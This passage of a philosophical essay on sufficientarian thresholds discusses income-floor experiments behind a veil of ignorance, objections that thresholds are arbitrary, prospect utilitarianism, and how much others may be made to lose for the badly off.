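| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

The table leaves out two Maryland groups that defined their floor relative to average income. The North American means were a little above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer used as a poverty level, but individual groups chose floors from $2,000 to $24,000. Members' attitudes to redistribution accounted for 44% of the variation in floors, and adding location raised this to 57%. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that groups reached the principle through impartial reasoning but settled the level of the floor through ordinary bargaining between people with different values.

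This supports Rawls's worry about how to set the floor. A group that chose $2,000 and a group that chose $24,000 both count as supporting the same principle, although a very low floor is almost the same as maximising the average and a very high one is close to maximising the minimum. One student remarked that too high a floor would be "kind of like maximizing the floor". The adjustable floor also made the principle a convenient compromise, because members who disagreed about redistribution could negotiate over a number, which neither of the two pure principles allowed.

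### Later experiments

Bond and Park (1991), Jackson and Hill (1995), and de la Cruz-Doña and Martina (2000) also required unanimous decisions behind a veil. Veil experiments have generally found little support for the difference principle, even with other designs. Only 9% of participants behaved in line with it in Traub and colleagues (2005), and 13.7% did so in Schildberg-Hörisch (2010). When 470 people at two American sites ranked the same four principles, maximising the average above a floor had an average rank of 1.59, where 1 is the best. For 58% of them, the group chose the principle they had preferred before the discussion.

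Whether people accept unlimited incomes above a floor seems to depend on where the incomes come from. In one experiment, income depended largely on simulated inheritance and only partly on effort. Participants still wanted a decent income for everyone, but most also rejected very large differences in income. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students often defended high incomes as a reward for work, so their support for unlimited incomes may not extend to inherited wealth.

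Agreement may also depend on having to decide jointly. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* reports a laboratory experiment that prompted some participants to state their moral views behind a veil. The prompt made their choices less selfish but moved their fairness judgments further apart, in line with the ideals they already held. Telling participants what their peers had chosen did not reduce this polarisation. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had a financial reason to settle such disagreements, because they had to agree to be sure of a payment schedule they considered fair.

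Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the original design with groups of AI agents. These groups also favoured the floor, more uniformly than the human groups did. The results varied with the underlying language model and the language used to describe each agent's persona. The agents' preference is weak evidence for the principle, since the models may have learned it from human writing, including accounts of the original experiments. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes an experiment on principles for an AI assistant. Participants could choose only between helping the worst off and maximising the total, so the experiment could not test support for a floor.

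### Criticisms of the experiments

The students chose between sums of money, which is only part of what Rawls and Waldron disagreed about. A table of incomes does not show whether people at the bottom would feel like full members of society. Maximising average income also does not necessarily maximise average welfare, because extra money usually benefits poor people more. The experiments therefore support an income floor more directly than they support the welfare rule applied to the five options.

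The booklet's wording may also have reduced support for the difference principle, which it described as forbidding any rise in income that did not also raise the lowest incomes. A version that allowed harmless gains to people with higher incomes, like Rawls's lexical difference principle, might have won more support. The example figures could also have influenced the floors that groups chose. Of the 61 groups that named an amount, 20 settled on $10,000 or $12,000, the two floors that appear on the sample slip in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's book. This is weak evidence of influence, because both are also round numbers close to the poverty level.

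The stakes were small. In the sample problem, someone in the lowest class would have received $1.20 under distribution 1 and $1.50 under distribution 4. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried wider gaps between incomes, and in other sessions gave each student a $40 credit that the group's choice could reduce. They also removed every mention of justice from some of the instructions. None of these changes significantly affected the level of the floor, but each comparison had only three to seven groups on each side, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

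Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, address the broader worry about hypothetical answers by validating an unpaid survey of fairness preferences against the decisions of impartial spectators. This makes small payments less worrying in studies of what people think is fair. It does not show how cautious people would be with their own lifetime prospects, because an impartial spectator's decisions don't affect their own payoff.

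Another difficulty is that real participants know who they are. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a wealthy person reasoning behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. Frohlich and Oppenheimer anticipated this criticism and found that students' social and economic backgrounds did not predict which principle their group chose. This is somewhat reassuring, but all the participants were university students, and only 18 groups chose anything other than a floor, so there was little variation to explain.

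Even a perfect experiment would not settle whether the floor is fair. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argued that agreement under impartial conditions gives it a claim to fairness. But Rawls used the original position to work out which principles free and equal people have reason to accept, and people may agree for poor reasons or overlook good ones. Deck and colleagues raise a similar objection to using agreement with human opinion to test whether an AI system's judgments are morally sound.

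The results count against the idea that ordinary people behind a veil would readily choose the difference principle. They matter less to Rawls's argument from stability, which concerns citizens who have grown up under just institutions. A half-hour discussion among students cannot show whether people who spend their lives at a guaranteed minimum would keep supporting the principle that put them there.

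## Is the choice of threshold arbitrary?

The groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments disagreed widely about where to set the floor, and many philosophers who defend a sufficiency threshold give no figure. Critics who call these thresholds arbitrary make three separate objections. The no-threshold objection is that moral importance doesn't change sharply at any welfare level. The arbitrariness objection, in its narrow sense, is that even if there is a threshold, nobody can say where it is. The groundlessness objection is that no underlying value explains why a threshold should matter.

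### Sudden changes in priority

Paula Casal, whom Timmer quotes, finds it strange that people who reach the threshold could "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". Richard Arneson thinks, more generally, that a small change in the morally relevant facts should not make a large difference to what we ought to do.

A shortfall rule with a line at 10 that breaks ties by total welfare above the line ranks (10, 1000) above (10, 11). If the first person's level in the first outcome drops to 9.99, the ranking reverses, and the other person's extra 989 units no longer count. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, give a practical reason to worry about such reversals. Nobody can measure welfare precisely, so a rule that violates continuity may give opposite verdicts because of a measurement error.

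### Finding the line

Arneson's objection to the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein illustrates the problem of location. Ripstein wanted everyone to have the resources for meaningful agency, and Arneson replied that agency comes in degrees and that no single degree of it creates a duty of justice. Timmer answers that two conditions can differ even when the change between them is gradual, as day differs from night although there is no exact moment when one becomes the other.

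This answers anyone who infers from a blurred boundary that having enough is no different from not having enough, but it leaves open what to do for people in the blurred area. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, suggests treating them as if they were below the line, putting the burden of proof on those who think they have enough, or leaving the decision to officials. The first suggestion in effect moves the line. If the unclear range runs from 8 to 12, everyone below 12 gets priority, and choosing 12 requires as much justification as choosing 10 did.

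How much the uncertainty matters depends on the choice. Adler and colleagues recommend testing how results change as the line moves. Among the five options in the earlier example, the plain shortfall rule selects S for every line above 7.5 and below 15. If the gaps are squared, the rule selects S from about 8.8 to 22.7. People who disagree about whether 9 or 14 is enough could therefore agree on S, but under the plain rule, moving the line from 7 to 8 would change the result.

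### The missing value

The groundlessness objection comes from Segall's *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* It applies to claims that meeting a threshold makes an outcome better, and he leaves aside claims about what people owe one another. He looks for someone whose good could explain why the threshold, which he sets at 20, is important.

Suppose a hungry person at 19 and a rich person at 21 would benefit equally from a spoonful of caviar. A threshold view favours the hungry person, but not because that person would benefit more. The reason can't be the good of other people or of the group either, because sufficientarians prefer (21, 22) to (19, 25), although the better-off person loses 3 and the total falls from 44 to 43. Nor can it be the virtue of helping, since the outcome also improves if someone escapes poverty by finding gold.

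Segall then considers a single patient, Bob, who is equally likely to be at 19 or 21 and must choose a treatment before learning which. One treatment would raise him from 19 to 21 but do nothing if he is already at 21. The other would raise him from 21 to 30 but do nothing if he is at 19. The first guarantees 21, while the second gives an average of 24.5. Absolute priority below the line favours the first treatment, even though its expected welfare is lower and the choice affects only Bob.

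Segall concludes that if the threshold matters, it must matter because of some value beyond anyone's personal good. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, and prioritarians can say that a unit of welfare has more value when it goes to someone worse off. Segall thinks sufficientarians have no comparable value to appeal to. Autonomy is good for the person who has it, but it is unclear what further value it has. If sufficientarians appeal to fairness, they have to explain why fairness demands less above the threshold, which is what they set out to explain.

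This seems too strict. The value that Segall allows prioritarians is close to a restatement of prioritarianism, so sufficientarians could equally claim that having enough is valuable in itself. Timmer argues that those who believe this should regard an outcome as better in at least one respect whenever more people reach the threshold, even if other considerations count for more. But sufficientarians still lack a reason to attach this value to one level rather than to the levels just above or below it. Prioritarians don't need such a reason, because their claim applies in the same way at every level.

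### What could fix the line

Zameska describes the sufficientarian threshold as the line between bad lives and lives that are good enough. Frankfurt's test for this line is contentment, which could mean either of two standards. The first is that people have enough when they are in fact content. This may give each person a fairly sharp line, but often in the wrong place, since someone who has adapted to poverty might be content at 4 and an ambitious millionaire might be discontented at 40. The second is that people have enough when they could reasonably be content. This standard depends less on their actual attitudes, but it gives only a range. Robert Huseby also appeals to reasonable contentment, so his line is no sharper.

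Crisp's test gives a range too, because compassion usually fades gradually as people become better off. He suggests that about eighty years of high-quality life is enough. Segall adds that if compassion only helps us detect the threshold, something else must explain why it is there. Crisp later wrote that he had in mind a form of compassion that "tracks just claims". In that case, we would need a theory of just claims to set the threshold.

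Martha Nussbaum thinks human dignity requires a minimum level of each of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Some parts of the list allow a sharp test, since a person either has the legal right to vote or doesn't, but health and play come in degrees. Nussbaum also denies that more of one capability can make up for a lack of another. As Timmer points out, this doesn't settle whom to help first if one person lacks one capability and someone else lacks another. Turning her ten minimums into a single welfare threshold would require weighting the capabilities, which she declines to do.

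David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen propose freedom from duress as the threshold, meaning freedom from significant pressure in the central areas of life. This looks more promising because it seems possible to achieve completely. Someone who is entirely free from duress cannot become freer from it by receiving more money. But pressure also comes in degrees, so deciding which pressures are significant again leaves a range of possible thresholds.

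Hiebert (2015), in *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*, examines several proposed thresholds and finds none that is both principled and precise. But a range is enough for many purposes. Timmer notes that after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed an exact threshold to see that many survivors lacked food, housing and medical care. The grounds proposed for thresholds work well for identifying such cases, but they are a much weaker basis for giving someone at 9.9 absolute priority over someone at 10.1.

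### Smaller steps

Shields's shift in reasons avoids the sudden fall in priority, because the weight of a further benefit levels off at the threshold instead of dropping sharply. The threshold also follows from the reasons, but it is only as certain as their weights. If the constant reason in the earlier example had a weight of 6 instead of 5, the threshold would be at 9 instead of 10.

Shields uses the same method to decide when parents are good enough to keep custody of a child whom someone else would raise better. They are good enough if their own interest in raising the child weighs at least as much as what the child would gain from a move, after allowing for the harm of separation. This standard is higher than the absence of abuse and lower than the best available care, and nobody has to stipulate it in advance. This is probably the best kind of answer to the arbitrariness objection,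 though it works only where there are two identifiable reasons to compare.

Using several thresholds makes the change at each one smaller. Suppose a unit of welfare counts four times below 5, three times between 5 and 10, twice between 10 and 15, and once above 15. The ranking is then continuous, as Cato and Chung say of Benbaji's view, which gives nobody absolute priority. But there are now three thresholds to justify. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who accept a minimum also have good reasons to accept an upper limit on what anyone may have, which would add another threshold.

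Adding more weighted lines also brings the view closer to prioritarianism, because many small steps approximate a smooth curve. If each line instead carried absolute priority, adding more would lead towards leximin. A sufficientarian who adds lines to avoid arbitrariness may therefore end up with one of these rival views.

### Prospect utilitarianism

In 2017, Hun Chung proposed prospect utilitarianism to keep the appeal of a threshold without the jump. It adds up everyone's scores, as utilitarianism does. The scores follow the curve that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used to describe how people value gains and losses. Each person has a threshold amount of resources, at which their score is 0. Each extra unit of resources counts for more as the person approaches the threshold, then for less and less above it.

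For example, someone d units below the threshold could score −(3d − d²/10), and someone d units above it could score ln(1 + d). Suppose two people in a lifeboat each need 10 units of food to survive, and only 10 units are available.

| Division of food | Scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | −12.5, −12.5 | −25 |
| 9, 1 | −2.9, −18.9 | −21.8 |
| 10, 0 | 0, −20 | −20 |

Under the rule, one person gets all the food and survives, whereas both would die if they shared it equally. The rule does this without a jump in scores, since someone with 9.99 units scores about −0.03, almost the same as someone with 10.

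In 2022, Ben Davies defended sufficientarianism against Chung's proposal by arguing that continuity is attractive only if it takes account of everything that matters morally. For instance, two outcomes with the same welfare may differ greatly in autonomy if people chose one freely and had the other imposed on them. Cato and Chung reply that this is a reason to care about more than welfare, but not to accept jumps. If a threshold of autonomy has absolute priority, a tiny change in autonomy can reverse the ranking.

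Nielsen objected that numerical examples mislead because they assume that a person can always have more of what matters. Values such as autonomy may be satiable, meaning that a person can have them completely. Cato and Chung answer with two possible relations between resources and autonomy. Autonomy is satiable in both, because it stays level above the threshold. In one, it rises steadily up to the threshold, while in the other it jumps by 100 units there. So satiability may show where a value is complete, but it doesn't justify a sudden change in priority at that point.

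They go too far, though, in saying that every threshold view concerned with how far people fall short must be discontinuous. A shortfall rule that ignores everything above the line is continuous, because a person's shortfall shrinks smoothly to zero as they approach the line. Adler, Cato and colleagues show this for a version that also covers risk. But the rule violates strong Pareto, since it treats (10, 1000) and (10, 11) as equally good. The reversal between these outcomes came from giving absolute priority to people below the line while still counting welfare above it.

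Prospect utilitarianism keeps less of the threshold's appeal than Chung suggests. On the curve above, five people's gains from 10 to 11 outweigh one person's loss from 10 to 9, which is the kind of exchange Crisp wanted a threshold to rule out. The rule also recommends taking the last unit from the person with 1 to bring the other from 9 to 10. That may be right if one of them will otherwise die for nothing, although Cato does not accept this verdict about lifeboats. The recommendation is much harder to defend when the threshold represents a comfortable life.

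Prospect utilitarianism also has to set the threshold somewhere. If the threshold is 5 units, the rule gives the two people 5 each. They get 6 and 4 if it is 6, 8 and 2 if it is 8, and 10 and 0 if it is 10. The division changes smoothly, but the choice of threshold determines how much the second person gets. Prospect utilitarianism therefore answers Casal's and Arneson's objections, but not the objection that nobody can locate the threshold.

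### Lines as political choices

Timmer argues that sudden losses of priority come from priority rules in general, not just thresholds. Under Rawls's theory, people whose basic liberties are secure may have to accept worse opportunities while the state secures the liberties of others. Their claims drop in priority as abruptly as those of someone who crosses a sufficiency threshold. Timmer thinks only a few theories avoid this, such as a utilitarianism that measures well-being as a single quantity.

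The comparison with Rawls's lexical ordering, which H. L. A. Hart and others criticised, is fair. But Timmer extends it too far by including almost every theory that values several goods. Someone who values both liberty and income can trade one off against the other at a rate that changes gradually. And Rawls having a similar problem doesn't show that the problem is harmless, especially since he can at least say that liberty and income serve different purposes.

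Timmer's stronger reply distinguishes natural thresholds from political ones. A natural threshold is a fact to discover, such as the income at which someone is content or the calories a body needs. A political threshold expresses what people owe one another, and its defenders need only show that the best account of justice includes one. The exact figure can then be partly conventional. If someone asks why the line is at 10 and not at 9, the answer may be that a fair democratic procedure chose 10 and that citizens can challenge the decision.

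Because this defence concerns duties, it also avoids Segall's objection, which was about the goodness of outcomes. It works well for public policy, where a benefits office needs a definite rule and any reasonable figure may be better than none, but less well as a defence of absolute priority. A vote can entitle everyone below 10 to support, but it cannot show that the smallest benefit to someone at 9.9 matters more than any benefit to someone at 10.1.

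Poverty lines are the obvious precedent for setting a threshold. Hiebert rejects sufficientarianism as a theory but thinks such lines remain useful because they give policymakers clear guidance and measurable targets. Adler and colleagues warn against defining the threshold as a percentage of the median. If the line is 60% of median income, a country with a median of $50,000 has a line of $30,000, and someone there with $25,000 falls below it. A country with a median of $5,000 has a line of $3,000, and if nobody there has less than $3,500, everyone is above it. The second country appears to have no poverty, although its poorest people have far less than the poor in the first.

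A fixed standard avoids this result, but someone still has to decide what it includes. It may also need revision when the cost of taking part in society rises. Such a revision differs from tying the standard to the median because it is based on what people need, not on how much others have.

### Whether the rivals escape

The difference principle has no sufficiency threshold, but it does need a cutoff for who counts as least advantaged. Rawls suggested including everyone with no more than the income of an unskilled worker, or everyone with less than half the median income. He admitted some arbitrariness was unavoidable. The cutoff can change which policy the principle favors. Suppose one policy gives the poorest tenth an average of 10 and the next tenth 20, while another gives them 12 and 14. The second policy is better for the poorest tenth, but the first is better for the poorest fifth,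 whose average is 15 instead of 13.

Rawls must also decide how to combine different primary goods into an index. Suppose one group scores 20 for income and 5 for the powers of its positions, while another scores 15 and 12. If the two goods count equally, the first group is worse off, with 25 against 27. If income counts double, the second is worse off, with 42 against 45. Rawls's focus on income classes reduces this problem, but the boundary of the lowest class still matters.

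Leximin avoids both decisions when it applies directly to individual welfare levels. However, it needs an exact ranking of levels everywhere, because a tiny difference at any level can reverse its choice. For example, if the first person's level is measured slightly wrong, leximin may choose (20, 21) over (20, 60). The same error would not affect a rule that minimizes shortfalls below 10 and maximizes total welfare above that line, because everyone in both outcomes has enough.

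Prioritarianism has no threshold at which the weight of a benefit suddenly changes, but someone must still choose how quickly that weight declines as people become better off. Shields cites Shepley Orr's argument that the charge of vagueness applies just as much to prioritarian principles. A particular rate of decline is no easier to justify than a particular threshold. But a small error in the rate changes the weight of each person's benefits only slightly, while a small error in a threshold that gives absolute priority to those below it can deprive someone of that priority entirely.

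## How much others may be made to lose for the badly off

People who agree on the sufficiency threshold can still disagree about how much others should lose for the sake of those below it. The table shows which outcome each rule selects in five choices, with the threshold at 100. Shields devised the first choice, and the next three come from Knight's *Enough is too much* (2021). The shortfall rule here breaks ties by total welfare, and the prioritarian column uses the Atkinson formula with γ = 2.

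| Outcome A | Outcome B | Headcount | Shortfall | Maximin and leximin | Average with a floor of 100 | Prioritarian | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1 | 99, 99 | A | B | B | Neither | B | B |
| 200, 99 | 100, 100 | B | B | B | B | A | A |
| Ten at 200, one at 99 | Eleven at 100 | B | B | B | B | A | A |
| 200, 200, 99 | 300, 100, 100 | B | B | B | B | A | B |
| 300, 101 | 150, 102 | Tie | A | B | A | A | A |

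### Helping the person nearest the line

In the first choice, two people start at 99 and 1. We can either raise the first by 1 unit to 100 or the second by 98 units to 99. The headcount rule favours the smaller benefit because only that gives anyone enough. The upward objection is that a threshold view may in this way help someone just under the line at the expense of someone far below it. The shortfall rule, maximin and leximin all favour the person at 1. Average with a floor of 100 rules out both outcomes, so the choice depends on its fallback rule for scarcity.

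Richard Arneson gives a more extreme example. A policy could raise millions of people from conditions like those of a concentration camp almost to the threshold. The same resources could instead lift one person, already just below the threshold, over it. The headcount rule requires helping that one person.

The plain shortfall rule faces a milder version of the objection. Suppose the threshold is 100, two people are at 50 and 1, and we can move them to either (100, 1) or (50, 50). The total shortfalls are 99 and 100, so the rule favors giving 50 units to the better-off person over giving 49 to the person at 1. Squaring each shortfall before adding reverses this, because the totals become 9,801 and 5,000.

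Some philosophers accept what the headcount rule implies. Dorsey (2008), in *Toward a theory of the basic minimum*, holds that an outcome is better if more people reach the minimum, whatever happens above and below it. Thomason (2012), reviewing Dorsey's later book *The Basic Minimum*, explains that people reach the minimum by achieving a "valued global project", a long-term goal that unifies their lives and gives them meaning. Achieving such a goal could be a much bigger change than a rise from 99 to 100 suggests. But if it makes someone's life much better, that person's welfare level should already reflect this. Dorsey would therefore have to say that the achievement has moral importance beyond how much it improves the person's life.

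He also argues that a society should promote the minimum rather than guarantee it to everyone. If a tsunami destroys six people's homes and society can help only five of them, it is just to help five. This seems right, but the shortfall rule leads to the same result when all six need the same help. Timmer suggests another case that favours counting people. If an injury is always fatal without surgery, it may be best to perform as many life-saving operations as possible. Both rules lead to the same result here too, as long as partial treatment does the patients no good.

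Zameska (2020) defends a revised headcount rule that breaks ties by total shortfall, and then by total welfare above the line. With a threshold of 10, it ranks (−10, −10) above (−100, −1000), whereas the original rule ranks them equally. With a threshold of 100, the revised rule still selects (100, 1) over (99, 99). Zameska finds such verdicts deeply counterintuitive, but argues that the alternatives are no better. In Benbaji's case of 100,000 dying patients, prioritarianism favours giving each one pleasant day over curing a single patient, while absolute priority for crossing the line favours the cure.

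To test this defence, suppose every patient is at 1, the cure would raise one of them to 100, and the pleasant day would raise each of them by 0.001. The day adds 100 units in total and the cure adds 99, so the plain shortfall rule favours the day. Maximin and leximin also favour it, because it raises the lowest level. The headcount rule does better here, because it favours the cure, which gives one patient enough. But if the cure raised that patient only to 99, nobody would have enough, and Zameska's rule would compare total shortfalls and favour the day. A life at 99 is almost as good as a life at 100, so reaching the threshold is probably not what makes the cure seem right.

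Timmer's more modest defence is that crossing the line counts in an outcome's favour but doesn't always take priority. The fixed penalty that Bossert and colleagues allow for each person below the line might work this way. With the line at 100, plain gaps and a penalty of c, (100, 1) totals 99 + c and (99, 99) totals 2 + 2c. A lower total is better, so (99, 99) ranks higher unless c is at least 97.

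A critic could reply that this only reduces the problem, since crossing the line is still a reason to favour the person at 99. Timmer answers that a principle can be sound as one reason among others even if it would be absurd as the only one. This answer is fair, but accepting it means giving up the rule that Frankfurt and Dorsey stated.

### Large losses for small gains

Choosing (100, 100) over (200, 99) takes 100 units from one person so that another can gain 1. According to the downward objection, people above the line may have to bear any loss under a threshold view for the sake of a small gain to those below it. Knight treats this as one form of a broader excessiveness objection that giving sufficiency lexical priority overrides too many other things that matter.

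In his next case, more people lose. Ten drop from 200 to 100 so that an eleventh can rise from 99 to 100. The total falls from 2,099 to 1,100, yet the headcount rule, the shortfall rule, maximin and leximin all select the equal outcome. They would still select it if a billion people had to lose 100 each. Average with a floor of 100 also requires the sacrifice, although a floor of 99 would not.

The second outcome may look more attractive than it should because it is equal. Knight points out that sufficientarians cannot appeal to its equality, because on their view equality does not count while someone can still be brought up to the sufficiency threshold. Defenders of maximin cannot appeal to it either, since they are concerned with how well off the worst-off person is.

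A prioritarian could reach the same verdicts only by giving extreme priority to the worse off. Under the Atkinson formula, (100, 100) beats (200, 99) once γ reaches about 70. In the case with eleven people, γ has to reach about 240, and higher still as more people lose. Leximin ignores the number of losers altogether, which no fixed value of γ can do.

Measuring several capabilities instead of welfare makes such conflicts more common. If each capability has its own threshold, even a tiny shortfall in any one of them can justify withholding a large benefit from someone slightly better off.

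Crisp could reply that his compassion principle gives absolute priority only to non-trivial benefits, and that a rise from 99 to 100 is too small to qualify. Knight answers that a tiny difference may separate a trivial benefit from a non-trivial one. Suppose a benefit must be at least 5 units to count as non-trivial. Raising someone from 95 to 100 would then justify any loss to people above the line, while raising someone from 95.1 to 100 would justify almost none.

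Small benefits to the same person can also add up. Ten separate gains of one unit could take someone from 90 to 100. If each gain is trivial, Crisp's principle gives none of them absolute priority, but it would give priority to a single gain of 10. The exception for trivial benefits therefore makes priority depend on whether the same total gain is treated as one decision or ten.

### Whether small benefits add up

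In the case of eleven people, comparing one person's loss with another's gain is enough to reject the equal outcome, since each of the ten would lose 100 and the eleventh would gain only 1. This comparison does not require adding up benefits to different people. The dispute about adding up concerns cases where each loss is small, as in Crisp's example of chocolates and pain relief. Robert Huseby shares Crisp's worry about such cases.

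Knight defends adding up people's gains and losses by appealing to equal concern for everyone. He quotes Parfit, who wrote that "each counts for one" and that this is why "more count for more". The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers matter in this way. Crisp considered a compromise in which numbers count for less among the better off. Knight notes that this makes it much harder for small conveniences to outweigh severe suffering.

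Ordinary practice also supports him. Nils Holtug observes that people build major bridges even though some workers will predictably die or be seriously injured, and most users gain only a shorter journey. Critics can answer that bridges also provide some large benefits. They prefer a case from T. M. Scanlon in which rescuing someone from electric shocks in a television transmitter room would interrupt a World Cup final for a huge audience. Most people think the rescue should come first.

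Knight therefore designed an example without large benefits. An airport can either repair a shabby terminal, with no risk of serious injury, or build a new one, which will probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Flights and employment would be the same either way, so the new terminal's only benefits would be shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings for ten million passengers a year. Knight thinks building it is justified. Sufficientarians cannot easily object that the construction workers chose a risky job, because they usually want to help people below the threshold even when those people are responsible for being there.

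Knight explains the different reactions partly by Iwao Hirose's point that people sympathise more with an identified victim than with a statistical one. But the cases also differ in risk. Each construction worker has only a small chance of injury, whereas the person in the transmitter room is already suffering. Someone who judges risks ex ante, by each person's prospects, could approve the new terminal and still put the rescue first. The airport example is therefore less decisive than Knight suggests about whether many small benefits can outweigh one person's certain and severe loss.

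### When a minimum becomes a maximum

Absolute priority would be fairly easy to live with if a society could bring everyone up to the line and then turn to other aims. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that this will never happen. He distinguishes people who lack enough because of low income from those who lack enough because of illness, disability, accidents or crime. He then makes three assumptions:

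- A society can give every healthy person a sufficient income.
- It cannot eliminate the other causes of insufficiency, even if it spends everything it has.
- Spending more on them will still help some people.

If further spending could always help someone below the sufficiency threshold, and such people have absolute priority, resources that would have gone to people above the threshold must go to people who are harder and harder to help. The threshold then becomes the most that people may have.

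Widerquist illustrates this with speed limits. Lowering the limit by one mile per hour slightly inconveniences drivers but prevents a few deaths and serious injuries. If slower traffic pushes anyone below the line by reducing their income, the government can compensate them with money, but it cannot compensate people who die in accidents. The limit must therefore keep falling until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars left, or the damage to the economy puts more people below the line than the lower limit saves. Even chocolate production would have to stop if transporting the ingredients caused serious accidents.

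He thinks the chocolate example misled Crisp because it looks like a single choice. One trivial loss seems unimportant, but a policy that ignores every trivial loss eventually takes away everything people have above the line.

Sufficientarians could try to exclude health and safety from the rule. Widerquist replies that this would be arbitrary for a view about welfare, especially since Crisp's own example involves relieving pain. Rawls's followers have a better reason to limit the difference principle to income, because that principle governs the benefits of cooperation. Adding a second, higher threshold does not solve the problem either, because that threshold could become the maximum instead. Below it, small benefits to enough people who already have the minimum could outweigh bringing a few others up to the minimum.

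The argument is strong, but it needs two qualifications. First, some people might still have more than enough if higher pay encouraged them to produce the resources that those below the line need. Widerquist thinks sufficientarians would find such incentives harder to accept than Rawlsians do, but a shortfall rule that takes people's behaviour as given would permit these incentives.

Second, the part about accidents depends on judging risk ex post, by the welfare people end up with. Someone at 120 who has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would lower this to 0 has an expected level of 119.9988, so there is no shortfall on an ex ante threshold view. But people who already have a rare illness are below the threshold on either approach, so the medical half of the argument still holds.

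Maximin has the same problem if it applies to individual welfare, since it favours spending on the single worst-off person for as long as this helps at all. If some people can never reach a welfare floor, the principle of maximising the average subject to that floor will always depend on its fallback rule for cases where the floor can't be met. Setting the floor in terms of income avoids this but leaves out illness and disability.

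### Giving the threshold limited weight

Knight concludes that sufficientarians should drop lexical priority and treat sufficiency as one aim among several. This requires that units below the line not be weighted too heavily. He tests a version that counts each unit above the line as 1 and each unit below it as 101. With the line at 100, the outcome (200, 99) scores 20,199 and (100, 100) scores 20,200, so the rule still favors taking 100 units from one person to give another 1. The weight has to be below 100 to avoid this.

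A lower weight brings back Crisp's problem. If a unit below the line counts 50 times as much as one above it, raising someone from 50 to 100 is worth 2,500, which is less than a gain of one unit for each of 2,501 people above the line. Enough small gains above the line can outweigh a benefit below it at any finite weight, so someone who objects to both Knight's cases and Crisp's chocolates needs a different way of adding up benefits.

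The weighted view also needs more justification than its rivals. The version Knight describes requires a threshold, a prioritarian formula, and a weight for the threshold relative to the prioritarian score. He finds it attractive that lexical priority needs no such weight, though he doesn't think this makes up for its other implications.

Knight also wants the weighing to include responsibility and desert. In his example, half the population work hard at socially useful jobs and deserve to be at 200. The other half had the same abilities but made harmful choices, and deserve to be at 90. One outcome gives the first group 200 and the second 99. The other gives the first group 100 and the second 200. A lexical threshold view selects the second outcome because it is the only one in which everyone has enough. Knight finds this deeply implausible, since the people who deserve less end up with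 twice as much.

This case counts against many rules besides lexical priority. If we ignore who has which level, the second outcome replaces 99 with 100, so every rule that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto must select the second outcome, including prioritarianism and the plain sum. Unlike defenders of those other rules, lexical sufficientarians cannot let desert outweigh sufficiency even after they add desert to their theory.

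### Unequal shares among people who have enough

The indifference objection concerns how benefits are distributed among people above the threshold. Casal, whom Timmer quotes, imagines a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation that includes rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best films, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of these luxuries to a few patients. This seems unfair, even though everybody still has enough.

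Suppose ten patients are at 110, already above the threshold, and the donation could raise either two of them by 20 each or all ten by 4 each. The headcount rule ranks these outcomes equally. So does a shortfall rule that breaks ties by total welfare, since the total is 1,140 either way. If the two patients would gain 21 each, the shortfall rule favours giving everything to them. Maximin, leximin and prioritarianism all favour sharing the donation among the ten.

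Some sufficientarians accept that their view is indifferent to inequality above the threshold. Axelsen and Nielsen find this indifference plausible once people are free from duress, and Philipp Kanschik argues that it is compatible with progressive taxation. But inequality can push people below the threshold, since Huseby thinks it may be harder to be content when many others are much better off. This gives no reason to object to the hospital's decision if all the patients remain content.

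How much others lose also depends on where the threshold is set. Thomason imagines a society in which 90% of people live in poverty and welcome it as a religious virtue, while the other 10% take the money that could have relieved that poverty. If the poor really value their way of life, everyone reaches the minimum as Dorsey defines it, despite widespread illness and early death. Sufficientarians can avoid this result with a more demanding threshold, but then more people will be below it, and giving them absolute priority will make others lose more.

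Huseby argues that sufficientarians can condemn discrimination as wrong without caring about inequality itself. Knight replies with a case in which the two best-off people who have ever lived have 999 and 1,000 units. The person with 999 has one unit less only because someone, now dead, racially discriminated against her. Knight thinks she should receive another unit if one becomes available. That seems right, but it may be because giving her the unit would repair a wrong. Knight also thinks she should have slight priority even if no one had discriminated against her, which is much less intuitively clear.

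A simpler response is to add another distributive principle above the threshold. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes being indifferent to inequality above the threshold from being agnostic about it, and associates Shields with the latter. Campbell Brown goes further and gives priority to the worse off both above and below the threshold, while keeping absolute priority for people below it. On his view, the hospital would share its luxuries among all the patients.

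Knight shows that this addition does not help when someone is still below the line. He compares (200, 200, 99) with (300, 100, 100). The second outcome gives one person three times as much as each of the others and is about twice as unequal on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. A prioritarian with γ = 2 selects the first. Brown's view selects the second, because one person's rise from 99 to 100 decides the choice before any principle for people above the line applies. Maximin and leximin also select the second because of the same one-unit gain.

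Stopping absolute priority at the line also avoids requiring huge sacrifices for tiny gains among people who are already well off. In the choice between (300, 101) and (150, 102), everyone has enough. Maximin and leximin select the second outcome, which takes 150 units from one person so that another can gain 1. A shortfall rule that breaks ties by total welfare selects the first, and so would Brown's view with γ = 2 above the line. Brown can therefore object to the hospital's favouritism without requiring such sacrifices, though he would have to require them if he used leximin above the line.

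### Which views the objections affect

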